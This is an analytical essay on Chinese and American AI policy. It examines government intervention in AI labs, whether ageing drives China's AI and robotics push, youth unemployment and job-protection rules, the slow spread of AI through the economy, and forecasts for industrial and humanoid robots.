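The US government has also begun to take an interest in what the labs discover. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks and protects codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work to go to a small team coordinating with it. The labs had already told the government about weaknesses they had found in existing cryptographic methods. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access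 to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

So the companies did part of what the NSA wanted, but the public record does not show how much of this they would have done anyway. A lab has its own reasons to keep quiet about a weakness that could expose its customers' data.

### Are the two systems converging?

Some of these events make the United States look more like China. Washington has a national AI plan, owns part of a chipmaker, punishes a lab that will not accept its terms and asks others to limit their research. China, meanwhile, has labs that list on stock markets, raise private money and choose their own research. Martin Chorzempa compared the two governments' plans in the DigiChina forum and found similar aims but a much larger role for the state in China. The Chinese plan's repeated calls to "accelerate" AI remind him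 of the Trump administration's support for AI "accelerationists", and the American plan is more explicit than the Chinese one about the "geostrategic value" of open models.

Similar aims are weak evidence that China and the United States are converging, because governments can want the same thing but have very different powers to get it. Some American interventions also have precedents. The NSA tried to restrain academic cryptographers in the late 1970s, and some later agreed to let it see their papers before publication. Federal ownership of a large share of Intel is a bigger departure from recent American practice.

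The main reply to the convergence claim is that American companies can still refuse the government, sue it and publish. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, took the government to court and won one of its two cases. Less than two months after losing the other, it completed the largest share sale in history. The nearest Chinese comparison is the crackdown on Ant Group and Alibaba after their founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised regulators. Alibaba accepted its fine without going to court.

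This difference is large, but it depends on more than the law. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could afford years of litigation and the loss of a government customer. A start-up that sold mainly to the military might be unable to use the same rights. The right to sue also protects companies less if judges usually defer to the government on national security, as two of the three did in September.

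Cryptography may become a clearer test of the right to publish. So far the NSA has only made a request, and the public learned of it within days. If Washington turned such requests into secret orders and the courts allowed it, American labs would lose some of the freedom that now distinguishes them from Chinese labs. China could also give its labs more freedom, for instance by letting DeepSeek's engineers travel freely or dropping its proposed controls on model exports.

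## Do population goals decide what the Chinese state does about AI?

Population goals explain part of the Chinese government's AI policy, especially in eldercare, but they do not decide the policy as a whole. Official statements cannot settle the question, because ministers can cite ageing to support almost any programme they already want. The government's decisions are better evidence, because a government that mainly wanted to replace missing workers would sometimes choose differently from one that mainly wanted to overtake the United States, or one that followed its companies.

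| | If China mainly wants to replace missing workers | If it mainly wants technological and military leadership | If companies lead and the state follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | AI policy grows as the workforce shrinks | AI policy responds to foreign advances and sanctions | AI policy follows companies' successes |
| Spending | Care, and the industries and provinces short of workers, come first | Chips, research and military systems come first | Money goes to companies that have already done well |
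| When AI threatens jobs | Officials keep automating, because workers will soon be scarce | Officials protect jobs where this does not slow chips or research | Officials let companies cut staff |

A government can have several motives at once, so no single result will rule out any of them. Conflicts over jobs reveal the most about its priorities, because officials then have to give something up.

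### Timing

China issued its national AI plan in July 2017, before its total population began to fall but after its working-age population had started shrinking. Emma Zang, in *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?*, writes that the working-age population (ages 15 to 64) peaked in 2014.

Chinese officials had ageing in mind from the start, but mostly as a problem that AI, which they already wanted for other reasons, could help with. The 2017 plan opens with the aims of seizing a strategic opportunity, building a first-mover advantage and making China a world power in science and technology. It then calls AI a new focus of international competition and notes that developed countries see it as a way to protect national security. The plan mentions ageing later, in a passage on public services, as one of several problems that AI in schools, hospitals and eldercare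 could ease.

The timing of policy also fits the demographic explanation poorly. The workforce has shrunk gradually, while official interest in AI has risen in jumps. The 2017 plan came two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat the world's best Go player, and later jumps followed the releases of ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1. A slowly shrinking workforce can make a government more receptive to such events, but it cannot explain why policy changed when it did.

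### Robots and AI agents in eldercare

The best evidence for a population motive came on 23 November 2026, when the NDRC and three ministries published a plan for services for the elderly and young children. Its stated purpose is to respond to ageing and the falling number of children, according to Science and Technology Daily's *“一老一小”服务体系建设加快推进* (2026). The ministries encourage the use of AI agents, service robots, wearable devices and exoskeletons, powered frames that can help a carer lift someone or an old person walk. They also want care homes to install health monitors, and they support trial areas where people can test the products, as Global Times' *China unveils plan to boost childcare, elderly care services with AI, robotics* (2026) reports.

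China had 7.68 million eldercare beds at the end of 2025, or about 24 per thousand people aged 60 or over. Most older people live at home and do not need a bed, but their number is growing quickly, and the frailest will need care.

AI is still a small part of the plan. The ministries set numerical targets for 2030 for nursing beds, how many communities have eldercare facilities, and the share of under-threes enrolled in childcare, which they want to raise by six percentage points. They also want to renovate 2,000 ageing public care homes. Xinhua's summary of the plan lists no target for robots or AI. Yicai's extract shows that the ministries only "encourage" robots and agents, so care homes don't have to use them.

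In a separate pilot that began in 2025, the industry and civil affairs ministries are pairing robot makers with care providers to test eldercare robots in homes and institutions until 2027. The industry ministry's role suggests there is also a commercial motive, since China's older people are a large domestic market for companies that also want to export.

Officials do not seem to expect machines to replace carers on a large scale. The State Council's employment plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for creating jobs in eldercare and childcare and training more people to do them. An exoskeleton that lets a 55-year-old carer go on lifting patients would fit that plan better than a robot that did the job alone.

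### Where the state puts its effort

Outside eldercare, the link between China's AI policy and ageing is much weaker. The state favours Chinese chips whether or not they will be used in short-staffed workplaces, and the third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan of capital. The government also spends heavily on raising births, but on measures such as child subsidies rather than AI.

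The motives are harder to separate for factory robots. McCarthy's *China has another solution to its shrinking population* presents robots as a possible answer to the falling birth rate, but also as part of Xi's long-running drive to upgrade manufacturing and make China more self-sufficient. That drive would give the state a reason to support robots even if births recovered.

In *The Quantitative Evaluation and Optimization Path of China's Artificial Intelligence Policies*, Zang, Ding and Li scored national and provincial AI policies by their goals, tools and forcefulness. The policies focused most on economic development and social goals, and less on national security. This is slight evidence against the leadership view, though a province is unlikely to publish its military plans.

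AI policies scored higher in the east than in the west, and higher in the south than in the north, which is evidence against the view that population goals drive them. The three northeastern provinces are among the oldest in China and are losing people quickly, so if ageing drove AI policy, it should be strong across the north. However, the scores measure policy documents rather than money, and the southern and eastern coasts also have more technology companies and richer local governments.

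The same analysis found that governments relied mostly on supply-side tools, which provide inputs such as money, training and infrastructure, and less on tools that create demand, such as public purchasing. A government mainly worried about unfilled jobs would have good reason to do more for the employers who could not fill them.

### Young people without work

China's unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached 18.9% in August 2025, the highest since the current method was introduced. It had fallen to 16.9% by March 2026, according to Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions*, but was back at 18.9% in August. An older measure that included students reached 21.3% in 2023.

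| Urban unemployment rate | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 16–24 | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| Ages 25–29 | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Ages 30–59 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| All ages | 5.3% | 5.1% |

*China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) gives the August figures by age, and TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) gives the October ones. Youth unemployment usually peaks in August, when graduates start looking for work, so the fall since then is weak evidence about the trend. There was no improvement from one August to the next.

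More than one in six of China's young jobseekers are unemployed, which would not happen if the country had a general shortage of workers. Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) notes that the overall rate is below the government's ceiling of about 5.5%, so there is no mass unemployment either. The figures also don't show that AI is causing the unemployment, and Scanlon points to weak private hiring and the property slump as other causes.

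The state may be preparing for later labor shortages, but a shortage of graduates is a long way off. Births last peaked in 2016, and children born that year will turn 22 in 2038. Until then, universities could keep sending large numbers of young people into office work, where language models are most useful.

### When AI threatens jobs

The State Council signed its employment plan on 11 June 2026. Planners name the mismatch between workers and jobs, rather than the shrinking workforce, as the main problem, and their minimum goal is to avoid mass unemployment. They want officials to be cautious about policies that would clearly reduce employment, and to maintain the number of jobs in labour-intensive industries such as textiles.

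The plan also provides for a system to warn of job losses and for research into how AI affects jobs. Local governments with enough money may set up reserves for employment emergencies. Stan (2026), in *China's five-year plan targets AI's impact on jobs*, interprets the monitoring as a way to reduce the political risk from China's own AI programme.

On 10 October Li Zhong, a vice-minister of human resources, announced an initiative to promote employment as AI advances. The early details in Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) mostly concerned creating and classifying work. The government had recognised 72 new occupations in five years, including AI trainer, and another 11 since the start of 2026. Official recognition can help people get training and certificates, but it does not mean that employers are hiring for these occupations.

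More specific guidelines followed on 23 October, with 18 tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). They contain the State Council's call for caution in industries with many workers. The full text also gives priority to AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. Officials thus have a rule for choosing between the two goals, which is to move quickly where AI fills a gap and slowly where it would put many people out of work.

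Under the guidelines, if an AI project in an industry with controlled entry could cause large job losses, reviewers should assess that risk before approving the project. The State Council also encourages companies to warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale, and to try a "buffer period" before anyone becomes unemployed.

These measures are milder than some that Chinese public figures had proposed. Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* describes suggestions from Lü Guoquan, a senior trade union official who drew on foreign examples. They included a 30% cap on the share of workers a company could replace in any one position, and an extra tax of 0.5% to 3% to pay for unemployment benefits. Liu Qingfeng, the head of the AI company iFlytek, proposed a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. The State Council adopted the grace period only as something for companies to try, and left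 out the cap and the tax.

Arbitrators and courts have given some help to workers who lose their jobs to AI. In a Beijing case that the city's labour bureau publicised in December 2025, a technology company dismissed an employee after automating the job. Chinese law allows dismissal when a major change in circumstances makes a contract impossible to carry out. The company argued that AI was such a change, but the arbitrator ruled that adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an unforeseeable event such as a natural disaster. The arbitrator ordered the company to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000).

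The bureau said employers should first try to change the contract, retrain the worker or offer another post. Scanlon describes what appears to be the same dispute and notes that the bureau made it a "model case" to guide similar ones. The technology site iXBT reports that a court in Hangzhou has also ruled against a dismissal after automation. Toyo Keizai Online's *AI大国を目指す中国が｢AIリストラ｣を許さない理由* (2026) treats such rulings as a sign of what the government wants.

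The rulings protect workers less than they seem to. A company can still cut jobs by letting short-term contracts run out or leaving posts empty when people resign. Many employees avoid arbitration because they fear a record of it will put off future employers. A company that loses may pay little more than it already owed. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) found that workers were still worried.

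Local officials have sometimes slowed the rollout of AI. After taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned against Baidu's robotaxis in 2024, the authorities stopped approving new vehicles and expansion to more cities for several months. One industry representative told Scanlon that Meituan had also limited its delivery vehicles under government pressure to protect couriers.

Scanlon argues that concern about jobs will limit how fast AI can spread, because the Party depends on rising living standards for public support and fears protests. The Wuhan case only partly supports this, since approvals resumed and robotaxis have since spread to other Chinese cities. So far, the threat to jobs has delayed AI in China without stopping it.

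This record fits the view that officials want AI for growth and national strength but will slow it down where job losses could cause unrest. It is hard to explain if the state wants AI mainly to replace missing workers.

### Could automation lower the birth rate?

Emma Zang, a sociologist at Yale, argues that Beijing's policies also work against one another. The government wants to raise productivity with AI, expand pensions and care, and persuade people to have more children. Zang thinks it can pursue any two of these, but does not have the money or political room for all three.

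Automation could lower births by making young people's work less secure. Companies use it to replace many entry-level jobs that used to go to new graduates. Young people without secure work put off marriage, struggle to afford housing and have fewer children. Those with jobs may also be supporting elderly parents, a burden that falls mainly on women. A policy meant to make up for a shrinking workforce could therefore make the next generation of workers even smaller. Zang has also argued that better wages, housing and childcare could prevent this, according to Feedbagel's *China's AI automation push risks worsening youth job instability and fertility crisis*.

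One reply is that labour shortages and unemployment affect different people, so the state could automate the factory and care jobs that go unfilled without making young graduates less secure. Zang accepts that there is a mismatch but thinks automation is making it worse.

How well the reply works depends on which kind of AI spreads. It works well for industrial robots but badly for language models and agents, which are better at paperwork and programming than at lifting patients. AI Plus promotes both kinds, but its best-known targets are for smart terminals and agents.

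There is little evidence yet that AI has reduced births. China's fertility rate had already fallen to about 1.0 in 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. Caixin Global's *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust* (2026) warns that AI threatens to speed up the decline, but also notes that the world's fertility rate fell from 2.7 to 2.2 between 2000 and 2023, so most of the causes must predate the wide use of AI agents. Zang's argument is a plausible warning about the next decade, and researchers could test it by comparing births in cities where entry-level hiring has fallen by different amounts.

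Officials do not seem to be weighing this risk when they make AI policy. In the employment plan, they promise a workplace friendlier to having children, but the promise appears in a passage about women's rights at work. The October guidelines on AI and jobs do not mention births. If population goals decided AI policy, officials would have an obvious reason to discuss a possible effect on fertility.

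### Higher wages can have the same effect

An ageing country may automate even if its government has no plan to do so. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared robot adoption across countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 55 to workers aged 21 to 55. Countries that were ageing faster installed more industrial robots per worker, and ageing accounted for roughly a third of the differences between countries.

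Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that middle-aged people do most of the physical work in factories, so when there are fewer of them, their wages rise and machines become a better investment. A country might also age for reasons connected with its industries, so they checked the result using birth rates from decades earlier, which today's robot makers could not have influenced. Within the United States, they also found more robot-related businesses in ageing areas. Those areas share a national government, so differences in national planning cannot explain that result.

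Rising wages can give Chinese factory owners a reason to automate without any encouragement from Beijing. ChinaFile reported that the average factory wage reached $3.60 an hour in 2016, 64% more than in 2011. For someone working 2,400 hours a year, that is a rise from about $5,300 to $8,600. If a machine that did the same work cost $7,000 a year, a factory owner would have lost money on it in 2011 but saved money by 2016.

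Stephen G. cites a Chinese clothing manufacturer that left an automated production line idle because it cost too much to start up and experienced workers still made better clothes. Government targets without subsidies do little to change such decisions.

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied industrial robots, so their finding that ageing encourages automation by raising wages may not hold for language models, which can replace young office workers as easily as middle-aged factory workers. China's local governments have also subsidised robots, so wages don't fully explain robot adoption there. But the finding makes it harder to attribute all robot adoption in an ageing country to the state. Evidence of a demographic policy would have to show that officials pushed automation further than wages already had, in the places where workers were scarcest.

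By contrast, Cai's *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025) argues that using less labour is only one way to raise productivity, and that law and policy should steer inventors away from technology designed to replace workers. On this view, the state should restrain the automation that the market would otherwise produce in an ageing country.

### Japan, South Korea and the United States

Ageing does not determine how strongly a government directs AI. Japan has the oldest population of the three East Asian countries, but its government leaves most of the work on AI to companies. Nearly 30% of Japanese people are 65 or over, far above the one-fifth at which Fortune (2026) calls a society "super-aged". Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang describe many government visions, starting with the "Super Smart Society" of 2015, but the ministries mainly help with training and publish standards for digital skills.

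South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, and its government is more active. Under its 2026 National AI Action Plan, the science ministry will set up training centres with regional governments. The labour ministry will run retraining programmes and prepare compensation for people who lose jobs to AI.

The Korean case suggests that a government can want AI because workers are scarce and still worry about the people AI displaces, since a retrained office worker may not want a job in a care home. The job protection in China's October guidelines is therefore compatible with a demographic motive, and is evidence only against the stronger claim that this motive comes first.

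The American government has no comparable demographic argument for AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House mainly offered workers training and help if they lose their jobs. It worried about a shortage of electricians and cooling technicians to build data centres. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang similarly find that the American debate centres on the loss of office work. Washington wants to lead in AI but does not present it as an answer to ageing, which shows that a large power can have that ambition for other reasons.

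### Cheaper remedies

China can also expand its workforce without AI. In January 2025 it began raising its retirement ages over 15 years, from 60 to 63 for men and, depending on their jobs, from 50 to 55 or from 55 to 58 for women.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that 10 million men and 10 million women reach the old retirement ages each year, that half of them have jobs the reform covers, and that these people all work until the new ages. Once the change is complete, 15 million more men (10 million × ½ × 3 years) and 15 to 25 million more women would be at work. Spread over 15 years, that is 2 to 2.7 million extra workers a year, while the working-age population is falling by about 6.6 million a year. The true number is probably lower, because some people will retire early and others already work past the old retirement ages.

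Later retirement costs the state very little and saves money on pensions, but it has limits. Zang expects it to do little for rural and informal workers, who have small pensions and often do physically hard jobs. It may also leave fewer openings for young people. The gain stops growing once everyone works three or five years longer, whereas better AI could raise output per worker year after year.

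Other remedies would use the people China already has. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai recommends changes to social welfare and household registration, which ties many public services to a person's home district. Rural migrants who could settle in a city with their families might work there for longer. Raising births has been much harder. RAND, an American research institute, reviewed Chinese policies from 2015 to 2025 and found they had not reversed the decline.

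A government concerned above all with a shortage of workers would probably have begun by raising the retirement age, the cheapest and most certain of these measures. China set its old retirement ages in the 1950s and did not legislate to raise them until September 2024, seven years after its national AI plan. However, the delay may have more to do with how unpopular later retirement is than with the government's priorities.

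## Can AI spread fast enough to make up for fewer workers?

Later retirement could offset perhaps two-fifths of the yearly fall in China's working-age population. Higher output per worker would have to make up for most of the rest. AI can provide that increase only if ordinary businesses use it and it lets them produce more with the workers they have.

### Ding's diffusion deficit

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them through its economy, a gap he calls a "diffusion deficit".

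The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry, as electricity is. A government can build a high-speed railway by directing a few large companies, but for AI to spread, small and medium-sized firms in many industries have to find their own uses for it. Ding thinks market forces get them to do so faster and more efficiently than central planning does.

The second reason is that China's institutions for training ordinary engineers are weak, although its top universities produce excellent AI specialists. A clothing factory that wants a camera system to spot flaws in cloth needs someone to install, adjust and repair it, which an ordinary engineer can do.

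Trivium adds a third problem: large industrial firms, especially state-owned ones, are poorly digitised. In a 2022 survey, only 4.5% of executives at state-owned firms said their digital transformation was meeting expectations. Another 60% said their firm was at an early stage, with changes limited to one unit or process. Software that predicts when a machine will fail needs years of records on temperatures, vibrations and breakdowns. A steel mill that keeps those records on paper, or in systems that can't exchange data, has to fix that before it can use the software. The survey is four years old, and some of these firms have surely improved. But the state wants them to lead AI adoption, and China still does far less of its computing in the cloud than the United States.

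China has also had success spreading new technology. Its consumers took up mobile payments and food delivery apps very quickly in the mid-2010s, robotaxis now run in more Chinese cities than American ones, and Chinese factories install more robots than the rest of the world combined. Trivium accepts part of this argument and expects new digital services to spread rapidly among Chinese consumers, who already use digital platforms and payments heavily, even if industry takes longer.

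These successes do not fully answer Ding's argument. A shopkeeper can accept mobile payments by taping a printed code to the counter, without an engineer's help. Only a handful of companies run robotaxis, and those companies mainly need permits. Most robots go to a few industries with many large factories. None of this shows that a firm with 40 employees can rebuild its work around AI. But some AI is nearly as easy to adopt as mobile payments. The same firm can start using a chatbot tomorrow to write letters to customers.

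Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, makes a similar argument about funding and expected most AI Plus projects to stall for lack of investors willing to wait. In the mid-2010s the government signalled its priorities, local governments and private investors paid for many attempts, and enough succeeded. But payment and delivery apps already worked, so companies needed capital only to find users and build delivery networks. AI needs further development in each setting. A hospital, for example, may need months or years to fit a model to its medical routines, its existing computers and the regulations. Singer also noted that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade.

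Investors have since returned to the leading labs. DeepSeek's October 2026 funding round alone was more than three times that amount. But labs spend their money on chips and researchers, so a hospital in a poor province still has to pay for its own installation. Local governments are the obvious source of help, but many are deep in debt.

### What surveys count as use

Surveys suggest that more Chinese than American organisations use generative AI, but that American organisations use it more thoroughly. Qian and Liu (2025) collected several of these figures for an economic simulation in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*.

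| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that regularly use generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations with "deep implementation" | 19% | 24% |
| Enterprises that have adopted generative AI (2023) | 15% | – |
| Employees who have used generative AI at work | – | 28% |
| People who use generative AI (June 2024) | 230 million | – |

Only the first two rows compare the countries directly. "Deep implementation" means automating a process from end to end or redesigning it around AI. If every deep user is also a regular user, about 23% of Chinese users are deep users (19 ÷ 83), compared with 37% of American users (24 ÷ 65). This fits Ding's argument fairly well, but the figures are more than a year old, and the gap could have closed or widened since then.

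Growth alone can't explain the gap between the 83% and 15% figures for China. Surveys of managers tend to reach larger firms and people interested in technology, and a manager may answer yes because one department has a subscription. A count of all businesses includes noodle shops and two-person workshops. The same problem affects American figures. The US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and in the summer of 2025 fewer than 10% said they had.

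China's AI Plus targets are even harder to compare with any of this, because the State Council never defined what the 70% and 90% refer to. Singer takes the 2030 target to mean AI applications across 90% of large parts of the economy. If officials count organisations that have automated whole processes, the share would have to rise from about one in five to nine in ten within a few years. If they count devices, China could reach the target just by people replacing their old phones.

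Statisticians could not tell from either count whether AI makes up for missing workers. They would need to compare output per worker in similar firms before and after the firms adopted AI.

### Robots in factories

Industrial robots are easier to count, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes annual figures for most countries. The installation figures below come from the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The density figures come from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, a Spanish report on the IFR's November release.

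| | China | United States | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 | 36,219 | 30,000 |
| Change from 2024 | +20% | +12% | −19% | −1% |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 193 | 323 | 452 | 1,066 |

China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States and 59% of the world total. It still has fewer robots per worker because its manufacturing workforce is so large.

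Older articles often give a much higher robot density for China. The federation's figure for 2023 was 470, which ranked China third in the world, ahead of Germany and Japan. But ameliakmichael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, worked backwards from the published numbers and argued that the federation had counted too few Chinese manufacturing workers. The federation now uses updated Chinese labour data. Its *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives 166 for 2024, which ranked China 22nd. China rose to 19th in 2025, when its density grew by about 16%, compared with 5% in the United States. If both countries kept up those rates, China would catch up with the United States around 2031.

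Industrial robots can't make up for China's shrinking workforce by themselves. The working-age population is falling by about 6.6 million a year, so each of the 354,000 new robots would have to do the work of nearly 19 people to offset the decline. Some of these robots also replace worn-out ones, and others go into new factories that make goods for export. The comparison somewhat overstates how much work robots would have to replace, since many of the people leaving the workforce never worked in a factory.

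The robots are also concentrated in a few industries. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), makers of electrical goods and electronics installed 96,400 of them, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. Together, these industries accounted for 72% of the total. The federation expects Chinese installations to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, partly because of labour shortages.

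Its president, Jane Heffner, credits China's progress to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. The strategy has probably helped. But one of its aims is self-reliance, and in 2025 installations by foreign suppliers grew by 27%, compared with 15% for Chinese suppliers. Car and machinery firms with orders to fill seem to have bought whichever robots suited them. Ageing doesn't determine robot sales from year to year either, since installations fell by almost a fifth in Japan, which is also ageing.

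### Humanoid robots and the Barclays estimate

Most industrial robots are arms bolted to the floor that repeat one task. A humanoid robot could in principle use the same tools, stairs and doorways as a person, so it could take over a much wider range of jobs. Forecasters looking for ways to offset China's population decline therefore turn to humanoids, although very few of these robots are doing such work yet.

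Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a global total of about 19,100, while Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of another industry body put China's shipments at more than 40,000. The sources may differ on whether a robot with arms and wheels counts as a humanoid, and industry bodies have a reason to prefer large numbers.

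How the robots are used matters more than how many there are. Counterpoint found that over 60% went to entertainment, research or producing training data, where people guide robots through tasks so that later models can learn from the recordings. About 19% greeted and served customers. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, together about 4,000 robots worldwide in six months. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, but a robot hired to dance at a shop opening could count as commercial in that figure and as entertainment in Counterpoint's.

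The start-up Galbot has tested a humanoid robot on production lines at the battery maker CATL, and Agibot, the largest producer, has placed groups of robots with makers of electronics and car parts. Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), but most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

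The best-known estimate of what such robots might do for China's workforce comes from the bank Barclays, which in May 2026 set its forecast of 37 million fewer workers within a decade against an optimistic 24 million humanoids by 2035. The calculation is simple:

share of the decline offset = number of robots × jobs' worth of work per robot ÷ 37 million

If each robot does one person's job, 24 million robots offset 65% of the decline. Barclays puts the figure at about 60%, which its analysts said "should be viewed as an upper bound", according to The Star. They made fairly generous assumptions about how much the robots would work, how long they would last and how many would stay in China.

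The result depends heavily on how much work each robot does. If each one does half a person's job, the offset also halves, to about 32%. A robot that works half as fast as a person can still do a full job by working two shifts a day. But it has to keep that up without needing a technician every few hours, and maintenance also takes workers.

The figure of 24 million humanoid robots by 2035 is even more doubtful. Makers will have shipped perhaps 70,000 worldwide by the end of 2026, and that total would have to grow by about 90% a year for nine years to reach 24 million. Other forecasts are much lower. TechNode reports a projection of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 by 2030, and Star Vision News reports one of about 2.6 million by 2035. If these are annual figures and shipments grow steadily in between, the total shipped by the end of 2035 would be about 8.6 million.

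| Humanoids in China in 2035 | Each does a full job | Each does half a job |
|---|---|---|
| 24 million (Barclays' optimistic scenarios) | 65% | 32% |
| 8.6 million (the lower forecasts, with every robot sold in China and none worn out) | 23% | 12% |

The estimate in the lower row is still generous, because some robots will be exported, many will break, and a good share will probably still be used for dance performances. Humanoids could make a noticeable difference by 2035 if they become reliable soon. For the next few years, ordinary factory robots and software will matter far more.

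### Skills instead of headcount

Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *China's demographic dividend has moved from age-based labor supply to skill-based productivity*, found that what people do at work has mattered more to China's growth than the number of workers. A demographic dividend is the extra growth a country gets when a large share of its people are of working age. Barclays, by contrast, treats robots as extra workers, which suggests that the number of workers is the main limit on China's growth.

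The researchers compared Chinese cities between 2000 and 2020, using two measures. The first was the number of people aged 15 to 64 for each person younger or older than that. The second was a skill ratio, the amount of high-skill work in a city's jobs, such as creative thinking, relative to the amount of low-skill work, such as controlling machines. China's census does not record what people do in their jobs, so they used a language model to match Chinese occupations with those in an American database that does.

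They then estimated how each measure was related to output per person across 289 cities, after allowing for lasting differences between cities and for nationwide changes. A typical-sized increase (one standard deviation) in the skill ratio went with about 9% more output per person, compared with about 4% for the age ratio. The coefficients were 0.088 and 0.036, so the skill coefficient was 2.4 times as large.

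In this account, an ageing city with fewer people of working age still produces less per person, and it also benefits less from its skills. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation fall in the age ratio reduces the benefit of better skills by about a fifth. This effect came from the shortage of working-age people relative to the old, while the number of children made no clear difference.

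Gu and colleagues also used the UN's low-fertility projection to calculate how much skills would have to rise to make up for ageing. By 2080, the skill ratio would have to be 63% higher than in 2020, or only about 13% higher if people could work until 74. If working ages stayed the same but labour shortages became 1% more costly each year, the ratio would have to double.

The required rise of 63% over 60 years is about 0.8% a year. The ratio grew faster than that from 2000 to 2020, by an average of 2.26% a year, but most of the growth came before 2010. In the following decade, the lowest city's ratio rose only from 0.74 to 0.77 and the highest city's from 1.07 to 1.14, which is a bit slower than the required pace.

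The researchers accept that past relationships may not hold over the coming decades. Prosperous cities also attract skilled jobs, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, although the result held up when the researchers used a statistical method designed to deal with this. For AI, the larger problem is that the data end in 2020. AI could raise the skill ratio by taking over routine work and leaving people with more demanding tasks, or it could replace some of the skills that the ratio counts as valuable, such as writing, analysis and programming.

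### How much productivity AI might add

Direct evidence that AI has raised productivity across the Chinese economy is still limited. Productivity growth slowed while robots were spreading quickly. Victoria University's *With a shrinking population, China needs new drivers of growth* (2026), by the economists Xiujian Peng and James Giesecke, compares 2012 to 2017, when China's economy grew by more than 40%, with 2017 to 2022, when it grew by about 30%. Productivity was the largest source of growth in both periods, but it contributed less in the second. Population change, which includes lower employment rates as well as fewer people of working age, reduced growth in the second period by 3.8 percentage points, or roughly 0.7 points a year.

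The slowdown doesn't prove that automation failed, since the pandemic and trade disputes happened in the same years. Peng and Giesecke think robots may not be enough to offset ageing, partly because China has less left to gain from copying technology that richer countries already use.

Qian and Liu are much more optimistic. In their simulation, output grows far faster once AI can produce things independently, and China could catch up with the United States or partly overtake it. But these results depend heavily on assumptions that have little support. Because 15% of Chinese enterprises had adopted generative AI, Qian and Liu assumed that AI agents would use 15% of the country's capital. They also based their estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy on one experiment, in which programmers finished tasks 55.8% faster with an AI assistant.

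In a more useful forecast they cite, generative AI raises labour productivity by 0.1% to 0.6% a year until 2040. China needs about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth in output per worker each year to make up for its shrinking working-age population, so AI would provide between an eighth and three-quarters of that. The forecast predates today's AI agents and could easily prove too low.

China's labour productivity already grows by much more than 0.8% a year from all causes. Bert Hofman, a former World Bank director for China, told McCarthy that productivity growth will stay well ahead of the decline in workers until the 2070s. In that sense China is already making up for its missing workers, and it would probably continue to do so without AI. Meeting the leadership's growth goal is harder, because it requires output per working-age person to rise by about 5.3% a year. AI would help, but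 on current forecasts most of that growth would still have to come from elsewhere.

### Who buys what the robots make

Workers spend their wages at other businesses. When a robot does the work instead, the income goes to the robot's owner, who is likely to save more of it than a worker would. If many firms automate at once, they may be able to produce more than people can afford to buy.

China already produces more than it can easily sell, even without millions of humanoid robots. Peng and Giesecke found that household consumption made a slightly negative contribution to growth after 2017, and investment in buildings and equipment fell in 2025. Foreigners can buy some of the surplus, but tariffs and slower growth abroad make that harder. The Barclays analysts are more hopeful about demand, arguing that a shrinking workforce creates "a vast domestic market to absorb millions of robots". But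 that market is for the robots themselves, and factories will stop buying them if they can't sell what the robots make.

The objection is strongest when a robot takes the job of someone who wanted to keep it, and weaker when it replaces someone who has retired, because retired people still eat, travel and see doctors. An older country has many consumers who do not work. Robots could supply them well if these consumers have money to spend, much of which has to come from pensions.

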